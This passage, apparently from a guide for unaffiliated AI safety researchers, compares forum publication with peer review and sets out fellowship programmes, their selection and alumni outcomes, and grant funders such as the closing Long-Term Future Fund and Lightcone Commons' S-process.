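LessWrong also has a slower check, an annual vote by users on which posts from an earlier year have held up. Citations take even longer, but they are better evidence when the later work uses the method. The logit lens became credible because later work used it, and its karma had little to do with that.

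### The argument over skipping peer review

Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, criticised this way of working in a series of posts on the Alignment Forum in 2023. He argued that interpretability researchers in AI safety had cut themselves off from the wider field and were renaming or reinventing its ideas. One of his examples was research on why single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, which overlaps with an older academic literature on "disentangling" what a network represents. *Mechanistic?* (2024), by Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe, also describes a split between the newer community and language researchers who had been studying the insides of models for years.

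Peer review has an advantage over forums because a conference can assign a paper to a reviewer who knows the older literature and is outside the author's social circle. Forum readers choose what they read, and many of them learned the field from the same posts as the author.

Defenders of forums reply that public criticism is faster, since comments can appear on the day of the post, while a conference takes months to reach a decision. Anyone can read the comments, including later researchers who might otherwise repeat the same mistakes.

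Public reading and peer review did not quickly reveal the most serious problem with sparse autoencoders. The method had been through both well before Korznikov and colleagues tried their partly random controls in 2026. Finding the problem required designing that experiment, and reading the paper more carefully would not have been enough.

Companies often skip peer review too. Anthropic published its 2023 work on sparse autoencoders and its 2026 work on the J-lens on its own website. It also invited outside commentaries on the J-lens, which are a serious form of review, although the company chose the reviewers. An unknown author can invite commentaries too, but will struggle to get busy experts to write them. Conference approval therefore matters much more to an unknown author, whose paper may have no other expert readers, than to Anthropic.

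### What can stand in for an affiliation

Moderators and readers use an affiliation as a quick guide to whether a paper is worth their time. An author without one can make the paper quicker to check, most directly by releasing code that runs. The author can find most of the minor faults that stop other people from running it, such as missing software packages, by downloading the code to a clean machine and following only the written instructions. If the work uses a small open model, a sceptical reader can rerun the main experiment in an afternoon.

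A baseline shows that the author has tried to prove the result wrong. For our researcher, that means comparing the two autoencoders with a simpler method, tuned with equal care, and with a partly random control. Small checks also help, such as the beginner's test that the J-lens program matched the logit lens when it should. A reader can understand such a check within a minute, and it rules out a class of programming mistakes.

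A prediction is most persuasive if the author publishes it before running the experiment, for instance in a dated forum post. It should say what result would count against the idea. Varma and colleagues strengthened their explanation of grokking by predicting new effects before looking for them, but a prediction can be less striking than that. Our researcher could develop the comparison on one model and say in advance what should happen on another.

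A known co-author helps an unknown researcher through nearly every screening step. If the co-author uploads the paper, the researcher doesn't need an endorser, but the paper counts as one of the co-author's two submissions for the month. The co-author also has a reason to read the paper carefully, because arXiv typically holds everyone listed on a paper responsible for its contents. The co-author must consent to being listed. Sigurðsson calls adding an author without their knowledge major academic misconduct, and unaffiliated people have listed whole collaborations this way in arXiv submissions. Even when the co-author has consented, readers may give the better-known person most of the credit.

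## Fellowships and what became of their alumni

A research fellowship can give an unaffiliated researcher an experienced co-author. It also pays a stipend for a few months, covers computing costs and puts a recognised name on the researcher's CV. Someone living on savings or a personal grant has to find each of these separately. Fellows give up some choice over what they study, however, and most need new funding when the stipend ends.

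### What the programmes offer

MATS, now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security, will run its next programme in Berkeley and London from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Fellows receive $1,600 a week, travel, housing and weekday meals, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. They meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, and most also meet weekly with a research manager, who helps when a project gets stuck. MATS also provides $24,000 for computing. At $3 an hour, that would buy 8,000 GPU hours, about ten times what the six-month budget for a lone researcher allowed. The terms have improved since summer 2026, when MATS offered a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing.

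The Anthropic Fellows Program pays more and lasts longer. Anthropic gave its 2026 fellows $3,850 a week and about $15,000 a month for computing. USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) says the next cohort should start in January 2027 and run for four months. Fellows mostly use open models and public APIs, so they don't usually get access to Claude's activations. The job listing *AI Safety Fellow* requires fellows to already have the right to work in the US, UK or Canada, whereas MATS can arrange US visas.

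At LASR Labs, a London programme, each team of three or four participants will work with a supervisor from 11 January to 9 April 2027 to take a project from research question to submitted paper. *London AI Safety Research (LASR) Labs Winter 2027* (Ogar, 2026) lists a stipend of £15,000, up from the £11,000 that LASR Labs offered the previous summer.

| Programme | Length | Stipend | How fellows get a research question |
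|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | 12 weeks | $19,200, plus housing | They develop it with a mentor, within the mentor's research agenda |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | About 4 months | About $67,000 | Anthropic matches them to a mentor and a project that fits its priorities |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | £15,000 | They share a project with their team and supervisor |

Wentworth defines independent researchers as those who decide for themselves what to work on, and by that definition none of these fellows is fully independent. MATS's *Autumn 2026* says its fellows gain independence as the programme goes on. They can also apply for a six- to twelve-month extension with a stipend, housing and computing, which could bring their total support to more than a year. About 80 per cent of recent applicants for the extension got it.

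AI Safety Camp, which forms teams around a research mentor for a few weeks, has a much smaller budget of $60,000 to $300,000 a year. With about 100 participants, that is $600 to $3,000 each. This is too little to live on for long, so participants need savings, a job or some other funding.

### Who gets in

MATS received 2,203 applications for summer 2026 and made 126 offers, an admission rate of 5.7 per cent. These figures come from *How many applicants made it to each stage?*, an unsigned analysis of MATS's application data on a separate website. The number of offers is consistent with the 120 places MATS announced in *Summer 2026*. In an older comment, Kidd, who co-directs MATS, put the acceptance rate at about 15 per cent.

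Language models did much of the early sorting. One screened out applicants who clearly fell below a minimum standard, about a tenth of the total. Others scored the remaining applications against written criteria. For empirical research, which includes most interpretability work, the score was

score = 0.50R + 0.35T + 0.15S

R stands for research skills, T for technical skills and S for soft skills. T is a weighted average of machine learning engineering (50 per cent), software engineering (30 per cent) and mathematics (20 per cent). Research experience counted in full if it closely matched the projects an applicant wanted to join, but at 60 per cent if it came from a distant field. This stage removed another 1,187 people. Mentors then reviewed the remaining 804 and ranked 189 of them. Neel Nanda ran his own selection alongside this one.

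Anthropic says it cares more about whether fellowship applicants can carry out research than about their credentials, and it doesn't require a PhD or published papers. Unaffiliated people can therefore apply, but places are hard to get. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited 17 talent programmes, including MATS, Anthropic's, LASR, AI Safety Camp and SPAR, which also pairs newcomers with research mentors. She reports in *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026) that every one rejects a large majority of its applicants.

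### What alumni did next

In 2024 MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, and 72 replied, a response rate of 46 per cent. Of the respondents, 78 per cent were working on AI alignment, with 49 per cent in jobs or internships and 29 per cent doing independent research. So about 21 people were doing independent research after a selective fellowship, and they would have needed another way to fund it.

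The survey's response rate implies about 157 alumni in total. The true share working on alignment could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the non-respondents were, to 90 per cent, if all of them were, although neither extreme is likely. MATS's website now gives 75 per cent for all alumni from before 2026, which is close to the survey result, but people who have left the field may be harder to trace.

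Other programmes report similar or higher figures with less detail. LASR Labs says that 90 per cent of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. Thomas-Walters found that claim only in recruitment posts, with no published report behind it. Anthropic says over 35 per cent of its past fellows later joined the company full-time. That is a good outcome for fellows who want a job there, and it also shows that Anthropic recruits through the fellowship. Only two of the 17 programmes Thomas-Walters audited gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims.

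Publication counts don't depend on who answers a survey. Of 295 MATS alumni from cohorts 5.0 to 8.1, 203 (69 per cent) had at least one publication after the programme, according to figures in *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of the same unsigned analysis. In the next cohort, 12 of 87 had one, but they had left the programme only about six months earlier.

Another MATS survey, in the third quarter of 2025, asked alumni how the programme had helped them. The most common answer was better research or technical skills, with 32 mentions, followed by a stronger CV (30), professional connections (24) and a reference from a mentor (21). Skills are ranked behind connections and credentials in the commentary on the results, even though they were the most common single answer. The other three answers do concern reputation or contacts, which unaffiliated researchers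 find hardest to get alone. The 123 respondents chose to take part and, according to the analysis, were probably more successful than average.

Chris Clay reviewed 647 profiles from nine fellowship programmes, which Thomas-Walters calls the largest alumni dataset in the field, and found that 72 people (11 per cent) had gone on to another fellowship. The share was 7 per cent for MATS and 20 per cent for ERA, a Cambridge programme. The data included people who were still on their fellowships, so the eventual share is probably higher. Several of the programmes also prepare people for policy work, so the average is a rough guide to careers in interpretability. A second fellowship might mean that someone couldn't find a job, or that the move into research took six months instead of three.

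### What AI Safety Camp paid for each new researcher

Of the 17 programmes, only AI Safety Camp has commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. In it, Holton and Yagudin of the consultancy Arb Research tried to estimate how many people became AI safety researchers because of the camp.

The evaluators began with a survey, which drew 24 replies, about 10 per cent of all participants. Four people said the camp had been pivotal in getting them to start alignment research. Another eight said it had nudged them in a direction they were already taking. Because so few people had replied, the evaluators also traced the careers of 101 people from three earlier camps. Of these, 21 had no AI publications before the camp and at least one afterwards, not counting their camp project. The evaluators then removed people who already had research experience in AI or a related field, which left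 eight whose careers the camp had plausibly changed.

Eight out of 101 is 7.9 per cent, and the evaluators settled on a range of 5 to 10 per cent. They then calculated

cost per new researcher = annual budget / (participants × share who became researchers)

If a programme has a $60,000 budget and 10 per cent of its 100 participants become new researchers, each new researcher costs $6,000. With a $300,000 budget and a 5 per cent share, the cost is $60,000. The headline range runs from $12,000 (a $60,000 budget and a 5 per cent share) to $30,000 (a $300,000 budget and a 10 per cent share).

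The true range is wider, because with only 101 people, chance alone makes anything from about 4 to 15 per cent plausible. The evaluators also gave a very cautious figure of 1.6 per cent, which assumes that the camp changed no careers among people who didn't answer the survey. At that rate, each new researcher would cost between $37,500 and $187,500. The evaluators compared their estimate with Long-Term Future Fund grants for people learning the field, which averaged $53,000 a year. But those grants can cover living costs, most of which camp participants pay themselves.

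Holton and Yagudin disclosed a conflict of interest. Yagudin and Gavin Leech, Arb's directors, had both attended the camp, and the report presents Leech as typical of the researchers the camp produced. Holton did the investigation, but the two directors and the camp's organisers could comment before publication. A more basic problem is that the camp attracts people already interested in AI safety, so some of the eight might have become researchers without it.

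### How much of this the programmes caused

That difficulty affects every figure for alumni success. What a fellowship adds is

effect = share of fellows who succeed − share of the same people who would have succeeded without it

Alumni surveys estimate the share of fellows who work on alignment after the programme, but nobody can observe the share who would have done so anyway. If the first share is 78 per cent and the second is 70 per cent, the programme added 8 percentage points. The second share could be high for MATS, which chooses a small minority of its applicants because they look likely to do good research.

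Thomas-Walters notes that 30 per cent of alumni in the 2024 survey said they would have joined MATS without a stipend. She argues that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered the field without help. Their answer could also mean that they valued the mentoring enough to work unpaid for it.

In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 78 per cent said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. Marius Hobbhahn said the same of Apollo Research, which he co-founded. A founder may know quite well how a company began, but it is much harder for alumni to judge what they would have published if MATS had rejected them. The 78 per cent also includes those who answered only "possibly", which is a weak claim.

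A better study would compare applicants who were narrowly accepted with those who were narrowly rejected. If the two groups were nearly alike when they applied, a later difference between them probably comes from the programme. Economists use this approach, called regression discontinuity, to study grants and start-up programmes. Thomas-Walters proposes checking who works full-time on AI safety eighteen months after the decision, with publications as a second measure. Researchers could collect both from public sources. The programmes already have application scores, but using them would require consent or another legal basis.

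None of the 17 programmes has published this or any other comparison group. ML4Good, which runs AI safety training and was not in the audit, published its own impact assessment in response to her post. That assessment had no comparison group either, but ML4Good said it would aim for one with its next cohort.

The method depends on selection being imprecise near the admission line, and some evidence suggests that it is. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* compared MATS applications with mentors' later ratings of the same people. Information in the application explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three cohorts. A coding test helped predict who got in but not how mentors rated them. Both results suggest that the last person admitted and the first person rejected may be much alike. They cover only people whom MATS admitted, so they don't show that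 it would do as well by choosing applicants at random.

MATS put 63 applicants on its waiting list for summer 2026. They would make a natural comparison group for the 63 most narrowly accepted fellows, but the sample is small. If people in both groups were equally likely, at about 70 per cent, to end up in AI safety work, chance alone could produce a gap of 16 percentage points between the groups. Pooling four cohorts of the same size would reduce this to 8 points. The analysis would also have to compare people within each mentor's ranking, because MATS has no single cut-off, and allow for anyone who later got a place from the waiting list. Rejected applicants may join other fellowships, in which case the study would measure how much better MATS is than those alternatives.

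In the comments on Thomas-Walters's post, Kidd objected that MATS aims mainly to get talented people into AI safety faster, so it doesn't need to show that they would never have arrived otherwise. He also opposed another commenter's suggestion to admit people at random, because mentors volunteer their time and want the strongest fellows, and because he thinks the field has only a few years before very capable AI arrives. Thomas-Walters replied that her study would need no random admissions and that speed is easy to measure, for example as the time until someone's first job in the field. Her reply answers his objection to randomising, and a programme that claims to save people time should be able to show how much.

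A harder problem is that a few people may account for most of a programme's value. A commenter from ML4Good estimated that the best three participants in a group of fifteen often achieve more than the other twelve combined. A comparison of applicants near the admission line would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that such people are also the most likely to succeed without help. That is plausible for careers in general, but a good mentor might still greatly change what a very able person works on. Her design would be more useful for deciding whether to fund ten extra places than for deciding whether to fund the programme at all.

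Even if fellowships greatly affect fellows' careers, they might add little to the field if each fellow takes a job that an equally good candidate would otherwise have filled. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people would complete research fellowships in 2026. Żurek's review suggests that the field lacks senior mentors and managers more than junior researchers. To find out whether fellows displace other candidates, somebody would have to ask employers who else they could have hired.

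Kidd also said that Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, had investigated MATS's impact in detail several times. It has never published the results, so outsiders can't tell whether it used a comparison group.

### The people whom programmes turn away

MATS made no offer to 2,077 of its applicants for summer 2026, including those on the waiting list. There is very little evidence about what such people do next, although one independent researcher has described getting a first paper on AI security into a workshop at ACNS 2026, a security conference. The researcher and one other independent researcher worked on it for about eight months, with two weeks spent checking that the idea was feasible, four months building and testing it, and four months writing the paper. At the $5,000 a month used in the earlier budget, eight months of full-time work would cost each of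 them $40,000 in living expenses. By comparison, a LASR team has 13 weeks to get a paper ready to submit, with a stipend and a supervisor.

The researcher thinks more people should work this way because fellowships have too few mentors. In their view, a committed collaborator can provide about 80 per cent of the correction that a mentor would. They also disagree with Nanda's advice to drop a project by default after each one- or two-week sprint. Moving on whenever work became difficult had kept them from producing anything substantial, and they made progress only after committing to one problem. They recommend submitting even weak papers to get reviews.

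One success can't show that this strategy is better, and it is easier to get a paper into a workshop than a main conference. The 80 per cent figure is a guess. Nanda's rule keeps people from spending eight months on a bad idea, a serious risk for anyone without a mentor to warn them.

About a dozen of the same researcher's friends had taken courses from BlueDot, which introduces newcomers to AI safety. Many applied to more competitive fellowships such as MATS, but none got in. Very few have published peer-reviewed technical work on AI safety, and those who gave up on research blamed a lack of mentoring and guidance. The sample is tiny and unrepresentative, but a survey of fellowship alumni would have missed all of them.

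## Grants decided by committees

Researchers rejected by every fellowship can still ask a funder to cover their living costs. An obvious place to ask was the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), where anyone could apply without an introduction. Between 2017 and 2026 it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million in total. The average grant, about $43,000, would support one researcher for seven or eight months at the costs in the earlier six-month budget. In August 2026 the managers announced that they were closing the fund. Unaffiliated researchers now have to apply to funders that work differently, some of which prefer to fund organisations.

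### How the Long-Term Future Fund chose

The LTFF was part of EA Funds, which collects donations and gives them out under the legal umbrella of a charity, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA). Most of the managers had other work in research, policy or running organisations, and judged applications in the time left over.

*Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) describes one of the fund's early rounds. The managers took applications for a month, then reopened them for another two weeks after a donor unexpectedly gave about $715,000. They voted separately, argued about the results and agreed on a list by consensus. They also met some applicants and contacted references. They disagreed about how much of the money should go to individuals.

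The fund managers only recommended grants. CEA then had to check that each one fitted its charitable purposes and that it could make the payment. According to the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) report, the managers recommended $923,150 but CEA distributed $875,150, because it did not approve two of the grants. One of them, $20,000 for work on preventing burnout, did not meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals, and the managers recommended a revised version in the next round.

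The fund was much busier by 2022. Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, who ran it at the time, report that it paid out $12.16 million in 327 grants between January 2022 and April 2023. Those sixteen months account for about two-fifths of all the grants it ever made. The average grant was about $37,000, and the median applicant heard back in 29 days.

The LTFF's managers accepted 37.4 per cent of all applications and 50.0 per cent of those that survived a first look, which implies that they rejected about a quarter straight away. MATS, a leading fellowship, made offers to 5.7 per cent of its applicants for summer 2026. A person's odds were therefore much better with a grant application then than they are with a leading fellowship now. The gap does not prove that the fund had low standards, because the two had different applicants and the LTFF's figure is several years older.

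The managers' reasons for choosing projects are harder to find. The Long-Term Future Fund's *December 2021* report explains that the managers had more grants to describe and little time, so most grants would get a one-sentence summary, with longer descriptions for large or especially interesting ones. It lists a $50,000 grant for John Wentworth's alignment research among the most exciting of that round. In the 2022–23 period, 52 grantees asked the fund not to report on their grants publicly. These grants totaled $1.41 million and, at about $27,000 each, were smaller than average.

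Two of the fund's interpretability grants, for Logan Riggs's work on sparse autoencoders and for Neuronpedia, look like good choices in hindsight, but they are well known only because the work succeeded. A fairer test of the fund's choices would follow up every interpretability project among the roughly 275 public grants from 2022–23. Some of these grants have only a one-sentence summary, so it would be hard to tell what the grantees had promised, and the sixth of grants missing from the public set might differ from the rest.

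### Why the managers closed it

In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (2026), Caleb Parikh, who led the fund, gives several reasons for closing it and writes that the other managers might not agree with all of them.

The first is that the fund was no longer so badly needed. Few others paid for AI safety work in 2017, but several funders now make many grants for technical research and for people changing careers.

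Parikh also doubts that he and his colleagues should spend more of their time on grants. A full-time person is best placed to handle small grants, which require working through many applications and coordinating with the staff who make the payments. But Parikh thinks full-time grantmakers lose touch with the work they are judging and become slow to notice important ideas that others overlook. The LTFF had relied on part-time managers for that reason. Some of them now have projects they consider more valuable. Oliver Habryka, for example, has started Lightcone Commons, a platform for distributing grants.

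The last reason is what Parikh calls institutional friction. Most LTFF grants gave CEA no trouble, but a good share of those he was most enthusiastic about were legally awkward or risky for CEA's reputation. His examples are grants to individuals, to for-profit companies and for work close to policy and advocacy. These grants took a disproportionate amount of time, and he adjusted what he would consider to suit CEA's needs. He thinks CEA's caution is reasonable, but he doesn't want to work within it.

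Grants to individuals are difficult for a charity because it may spend money only on its charitable purposes. If it funds another charity, the recipient has the same legal duty and usually has accounts to show that it complies. If it funds a person, it must check for itself that the money pays for research that benefits the public. These checks take much the same effort whatever the size of the grant. If they cost $2,000 in staff time, that would be nearly 5 per cent of a $43,000 grant but only 0.2 per cent of a $1 million one, so a funder under pressure has good reason to make fewer, larger grants.

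Parikh presents the friction as a matter of preference, and CEA's replacement fund still accepts individuals, so the law was not necessarily why the original fund closed. He says CEA is trying to make grants to individuals easier.

The LTFF had about $3.7 million left. Its managers decided to direct $2.8 million of this themselves, mainly through the first round of Lightcone Commons, and to give the other $0.9 million to CEA's new fund. At the LTFF's average grant size, $2.8 million would pay for about 65 more grants. Applicants still waiting for an answer did not have to reapply if they had let the fund share their applications.

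Habryka was therefore a manager of the fund giving the money, the founder of the platform that would distribute it, and one of the people advising on where it should go. Lightcone Commons agreed to waive its usual 5 per cent fee, which would have been $140,000 on $2.8 million. A reader commented under Parikh's post that the fee was a smaller problem than the personal ties in such a small field, where many recipients will be friends or former colleagues of the people funding them. The reader thought this was unavoidable, and acceptable as long as everyone recognised it. An unknown applicant may find it less acceptable, since Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind Lightcone Commons, also runs LessWrong, where many independent researchers try to build a reputation.

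### A new fund that wants new organisations

CEA's replacement for the LTFF is the Transformative AI Fund. Lowe Lundin, who used to run AI grantmaking at the Astralis Foundation, leads it full-time, and Parikh advises him. The fund takes applications from anyone at any time, as the LTFF did. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and it expects to make very few above $300,000.

The seed grant would pay for only about 21 grants of the LTFF's average size, or six of $150,000. Lundin's team is looking for more donors and plans to publish quarterly reports, starting before the end of 2026. It has not yet promised applicants a response time and has warned that the first few months will be slower.

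The new team thinks the field has plenty of fellowships, courses and training grants but too few organisations that can hire people and run projects. It hopes to make the first step cheaper for founders, and says a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens. Weronika Żurek found a shortage of senior mentors and managers, which gives some support to the team's view of the field but also poses a difficulty, because new organisations need those managers.

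A researcher who wants six months' pay to compare sparse autoencoders can apply to this fund, but the proposal would do little for the fund's main aim because it would produce a paper and no new employer. The same person might do better with a plan to rerun other people's interpretability experiments as a regular service, or to maintain a tool that others need. Neuronpedia, which began as one person's project, took this path. But founders have to raise money and manage people, and someone who became independent to have more time for research may not want to do either.

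### How the S-process works

Lightcone Commons uses the S-process instead of a committee vote. This method combines several people's priorities into one set of grants. The S stands for simulation, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023), which has long used the method to advise Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, and other donors. The method has helped distribute more than $100 million.

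Each evaluator begins by estimating how much good the next dollar would do for each project, given what the project has already received. For example, an evaluator comparing an independent researcher with a small laboratory might assign a value of 10 per dollar to the researcher's first $30,000, for living costs, 8 to the laboratory's first $200,000, and 6 to the researcher's next $5,000, for extra computing. The evaluator would then fund them in that order.

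Funders can rank projects, or they can rank evaluators and let them choose the projects. A funder who ranks Alice above Bob might fund her recommendations first, until the next grant on her list looks no better than the first on Bob's, and then divide further money between their recommendations.

When two funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their total budgets. Suppose that one has $1 million to give away and would like a project to receive up to $100,000, while another has $3 million and would go up to $150,000. Both want to pay for the first $100,000, so they divide it one to three:

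smaller funder: $100,000 × 1/4 = $25,000

larger funder: $100,000 × 3/4 = $75,000

Only the larger funder wants to pay for the next $50,000, so it covers that amount alone, which brings its total to $125,000. The project receives $150,000.

This rule addresses a familiar problem among donors, which is that when several people like a project, each would prefer the others to pay for it. In the example, the smaller funder could save $25,000 by pretending not to care about the project, and the larger one would then pay the full $150,000. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, thezvi (2026), who was one of the first round's evaluators, admits that people can game the system to some extent but thinks it would be obvious if they did. By default, every funder and evaluator can see the evaluators' rankings, which helps expose gaming, but it would be hard to catch someone who liked a project and never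 told anybody.

For an unknown researcher, the main attraction of Lightcone Commons is that one evaluator's support can be enough to get funded. Under the LTFF's early system, an application had to get through a discussion among several managers. On Lightcone Commons, an evaluator who has $500,000 of funders' money behind them and ranks a $35,000 project first can fund it even if every other evaluator ignores it, and nobody has a veto. This should help unusual projects that divide opinion, but it also removes a check on a single evaluator's bad judgement or favouritism towards friends.

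In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's rounds, every evaluator must at least skim every application. Habryka has dropped that rule for Lightcone Commons so that evaluators can stick to subjects they know. A screening team reads and labels every application, but none is guaranteed a thorough assessment. Interpretability applicants therefore depend on at least one evaluator being able to tell a good experiment on a language model's activations from a poor one.

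The evaluators' pay may also work against small projects. They receive 2 per cent of the money that funders direct through them, and the platform charges another 3 per cent. An evaluator therefore earns $700 on a $35,000 grant and $20,000 on a $1 million grant, though the larger application may take little longer to read. Habryka says that many of the best grants are small, and evaluators who recommend only large, safe organisations may find that funders stop listening to them. Even so, evaluators earn nothing extra for spending a day on an unknown person's code.

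### Applying to Lightcone Commons

The form has four questions: what the applicant is working on, what they would do with the money, who is involved, and some practical details. Lightcone Commons' *Apply for funding* explains that individuals are eligible. If their work counts as charitable, the platform provides fiscal sponsorship, so they don't have to deal with the legal problem that troubled Parikh. Publicly available safety research has a good chance of qualifying. If it doesn't, the applicant can still get money from funders who are free to make other kinds of grant.

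Habryka has found it almost impossible to send money to Russia or India, so applicants there will probably get nothing. Evaluators may show an application to outside experts and may say publicly that the person applied, which could be awkward for someone who hasn't told their employer.

The timetable is a bigger problem for people without savings. Lightcone Commons plans a round every three months and closes applications two months before it announces the grants. A person who applied just before the first deadline, on 22 August 2026, could expect an answer around 22 October. Someone a day late would wait until about 22 January, and the money could take another month to arrive. At $5,000 a month, living costs for the five months before the answer would come to $25,000, about 70 per cent of the $35,000 grant in the example. The LTFF's median response time in 2022–23 was about a month.

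A second route is meant to be faster: a funder can give a trusted person a budget for direct grants, to pay out without waiting for the round. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it $40,000, the first $10,000 goes back into the grantor's budget and the project gets the other $30,000. Grantors can therefore act early without losing money on projects that the evaluators also like. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get some money within two weeks, but he expected few direct grants in the first round.

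He expected that round to distribute between $15 million and $25 million. The figure in Habryka's announcement, *Lightcone Commons*, is about $20 million. The best-known donors were Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. The LTFF and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, where some of the LTFF's managers will continue to work part-time, planned to put in about $2 million each. The LTFF has a habit of backing individuals, but its money was a small part of the total, perhaps a fifth if both funds are counted.

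By mid-November, Lightcone Commons had decided the first round's grants and published a report on them. Each funder chooses whether to make its grants public, so counting the individuals named would give only the minimum number who received money. The LTFF's experience suggests that the unpublished grants could be smaller than average.

### What other funders offer one person

The Survival and Flourishing Fund still runs its own rounds. Shapira, who was one of the evaluators, said in *URGENT — Someone Is Funding YOU To Help Lower P(Doom) Right Now!* (2026) that the 2026 round would give away $20 million to $40 million. His account of Tallinn's priorities includes safety certificates for data centres, limits on training runs and ways to switch AI systems off. Interpretability is not on the list, but the fund has supported Neuronpedia. Applicants have usually needed a small advance, called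 a speculation grant, before the evaluators would consider them on equal terms, though evaluators can now add applicants who did not get one. The advance is an extra hurdle for someone without contacts, because one of the people who award these grants has to take an interest first.

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has directly funded at least one unaffiliated interpretability researcher, Robert Huben. He wrote the 2023 sparse autoencoder paper with several co-authors, so his grant doesn't show how the funder would judge an application from a newcomer it doesn't know.

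The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), offers more money than most individuals would ask for. Its grants typically run from £50,000 to £1 million, sometimes with computing and expert advice, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. At that article's exchange rate, the lower figure is about $63,000. The earlier six-month budget of $33,624 is about half of that, though a full year at the same rate of spending would just reach it. UK AISI received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, shortlisted 101 and funded 60. It counts applicants by institution, which suggests that few applicants worked alone.

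ACX Grants, run by the blog Astral Codex Ten, covers many subjects besides AI. It received 654 applications in 2025 and funded 42, or 6.4 per cent. According to Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), the organisers turned down some good ideas because they couldn't evaluate the proposal deeply enough to feel comfortable with it, had a conflict of interest or ran out of money. A rejection is therefore weak evidence of a proposal's quality, as it is for conference papers. The organisers also thought that a few applicants were suffering from delusions encouraged by chatbots, a problem familiar to LessWrong's moderators.

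Some funders offer computing instead of cash, or alongside it. In August 2026 Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, began giving safety researchers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its service for training open models. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) lists suggested topics, but applicants can propose others. For a self-supported researcher who needs to train larger models, the credits could be worth more than a small cash grant, though they can't cover living costs. The Foresight Institute, a non-profit, offers money, computing and office space at its centres in San Francisco and Berlin. According to its *AI for Science & Safety Nodes*, the institute gives priority to people who will work there in person, and its last deadline was 31 October 2026.

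| Funder | What one unaffiliated person could apply for | Scale and odds |
|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund (closing) | A personal grant at any time | About $37,000 on average; 37% accepted in 2022–23 |
| Transformative AI Fund | A personal grant at any time, though new organisations are the main aim | Typically below $150,000; no results yet |
| Lightcone Commons | A personal grant, with fiscal sponsorship if the work is charitable | $15–25 million expected in the first round |
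| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Project funding, usually after a speculation grant | $20–40 million planned for 2026 |
| Alignment Project | A research project costing at least about £50,000 | 60 funded from more than 800 applications |
| ACX Grants | A project on almost any subject | 42 funded from 654 applications |
| Thinking Machines Lab | Computing only | Up to $50,000 in credits |

Applying to several of these is sensible, but it may not replace what the LTFF offered. If someone had a typical applicant's chance at both ACX Grants and the Alignment Project, and the two decisions were unrelated, the chance of at least one grant would be

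1 − (612/654 × 740/800) = 13.4%

That is about a third of the LTFF's acceptance rate in 2022–23, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different years and different kinds of applicants.

The list also makes funding look more varied than it is. Tallinn provides much of the money for both the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons. Moskovitz is the main donor behind Coefficient Giving and also joined Lightcone Commons' first round. An applicant who tries all three will have different judges, which helps because expert judges disagree so much. But if Tallinn and Moskovitz both lost interest in interpretability, all three sources would shrink.

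### Money from AI company staff

Anthropic's co-founders and employees may become a much larger group of donors. The company listed its shares on the stock market in November 2026, and many of its staff own some. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that all the co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and that employees had pledged shares worth billions of dollars, which the company had promised to match. The pledges are not limited to AI safety, let alone interpretability, and the shares can fall in value before anyone sells them.

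Companies that go public commonly bar employees from selling their shares for the first 90 to 180 days. A ban of that length on Anthropic's shares would end between February and May 2027, and donors would then still need to choose where to give.

Parikh says that new funders regularly ask the LTFF's managers for advice and that people are already working out how to use billions of dollars from AI company employees. In an essay on American philanthropy, Nan Ransohoff estimates that wealth from AI could add between $37 billion and $100 billion a year to what people intend to give, across all causes. The estimate is a guess, and people often give less than they intend or give it later, but a thousandth of the lower figure would still be $37 million a year, more than the LTFF gave away in its whole existence.

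With so much money, the difficulty would be finding people to judge the applications. Giving away $1 billion in grants of $43,000 would take more than 23,000 grants, about 28 times as many as the LTFF made in nine years. Giving $10 million each to a hundred organisations would be far easier. A funder in a hurry might do what Coefficient Giving did. Partly because it expected donations to grow, it raised its 2026 support for charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator, from $175 million to $1 billion. GiveWell already had a list of charities that could use the money, but nobody has a similar list of independent interpretability researchers.

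Many wealthy Americans give through donor-advised funds, which are accounts held at a charity. The donor gets the tax relief immediately and recommends grants later. US law doesn't let these accounts make grants directly to individuals, so the money has to pass through a charity that will take responsibility for the work. Independent researchers will therefore rely even more on fiscal sponsors and on platforms that provide sponsorship, such as Lightcone Commons.

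The case for individuals is better if the new donors choose projects personally. Someone who works on interpretability at Anthropic can tell within an hour whether a stranger's experiment has a sensible baseline, which most professional grantmakers can't. Lightcone Commons is open to funders who think they may well give at least $50,000 in a round, and they can back single projects or give a colleague a budget for direct grants. A few dozen employees who did this would add more expert attention than the LTFF ever had. But Habryka suggests that funders allow about 50 hours to choose projects themselves, or two or three if they bring an evaluator they already trust. Most people with demanding jobs will be tempted by the quicker option.

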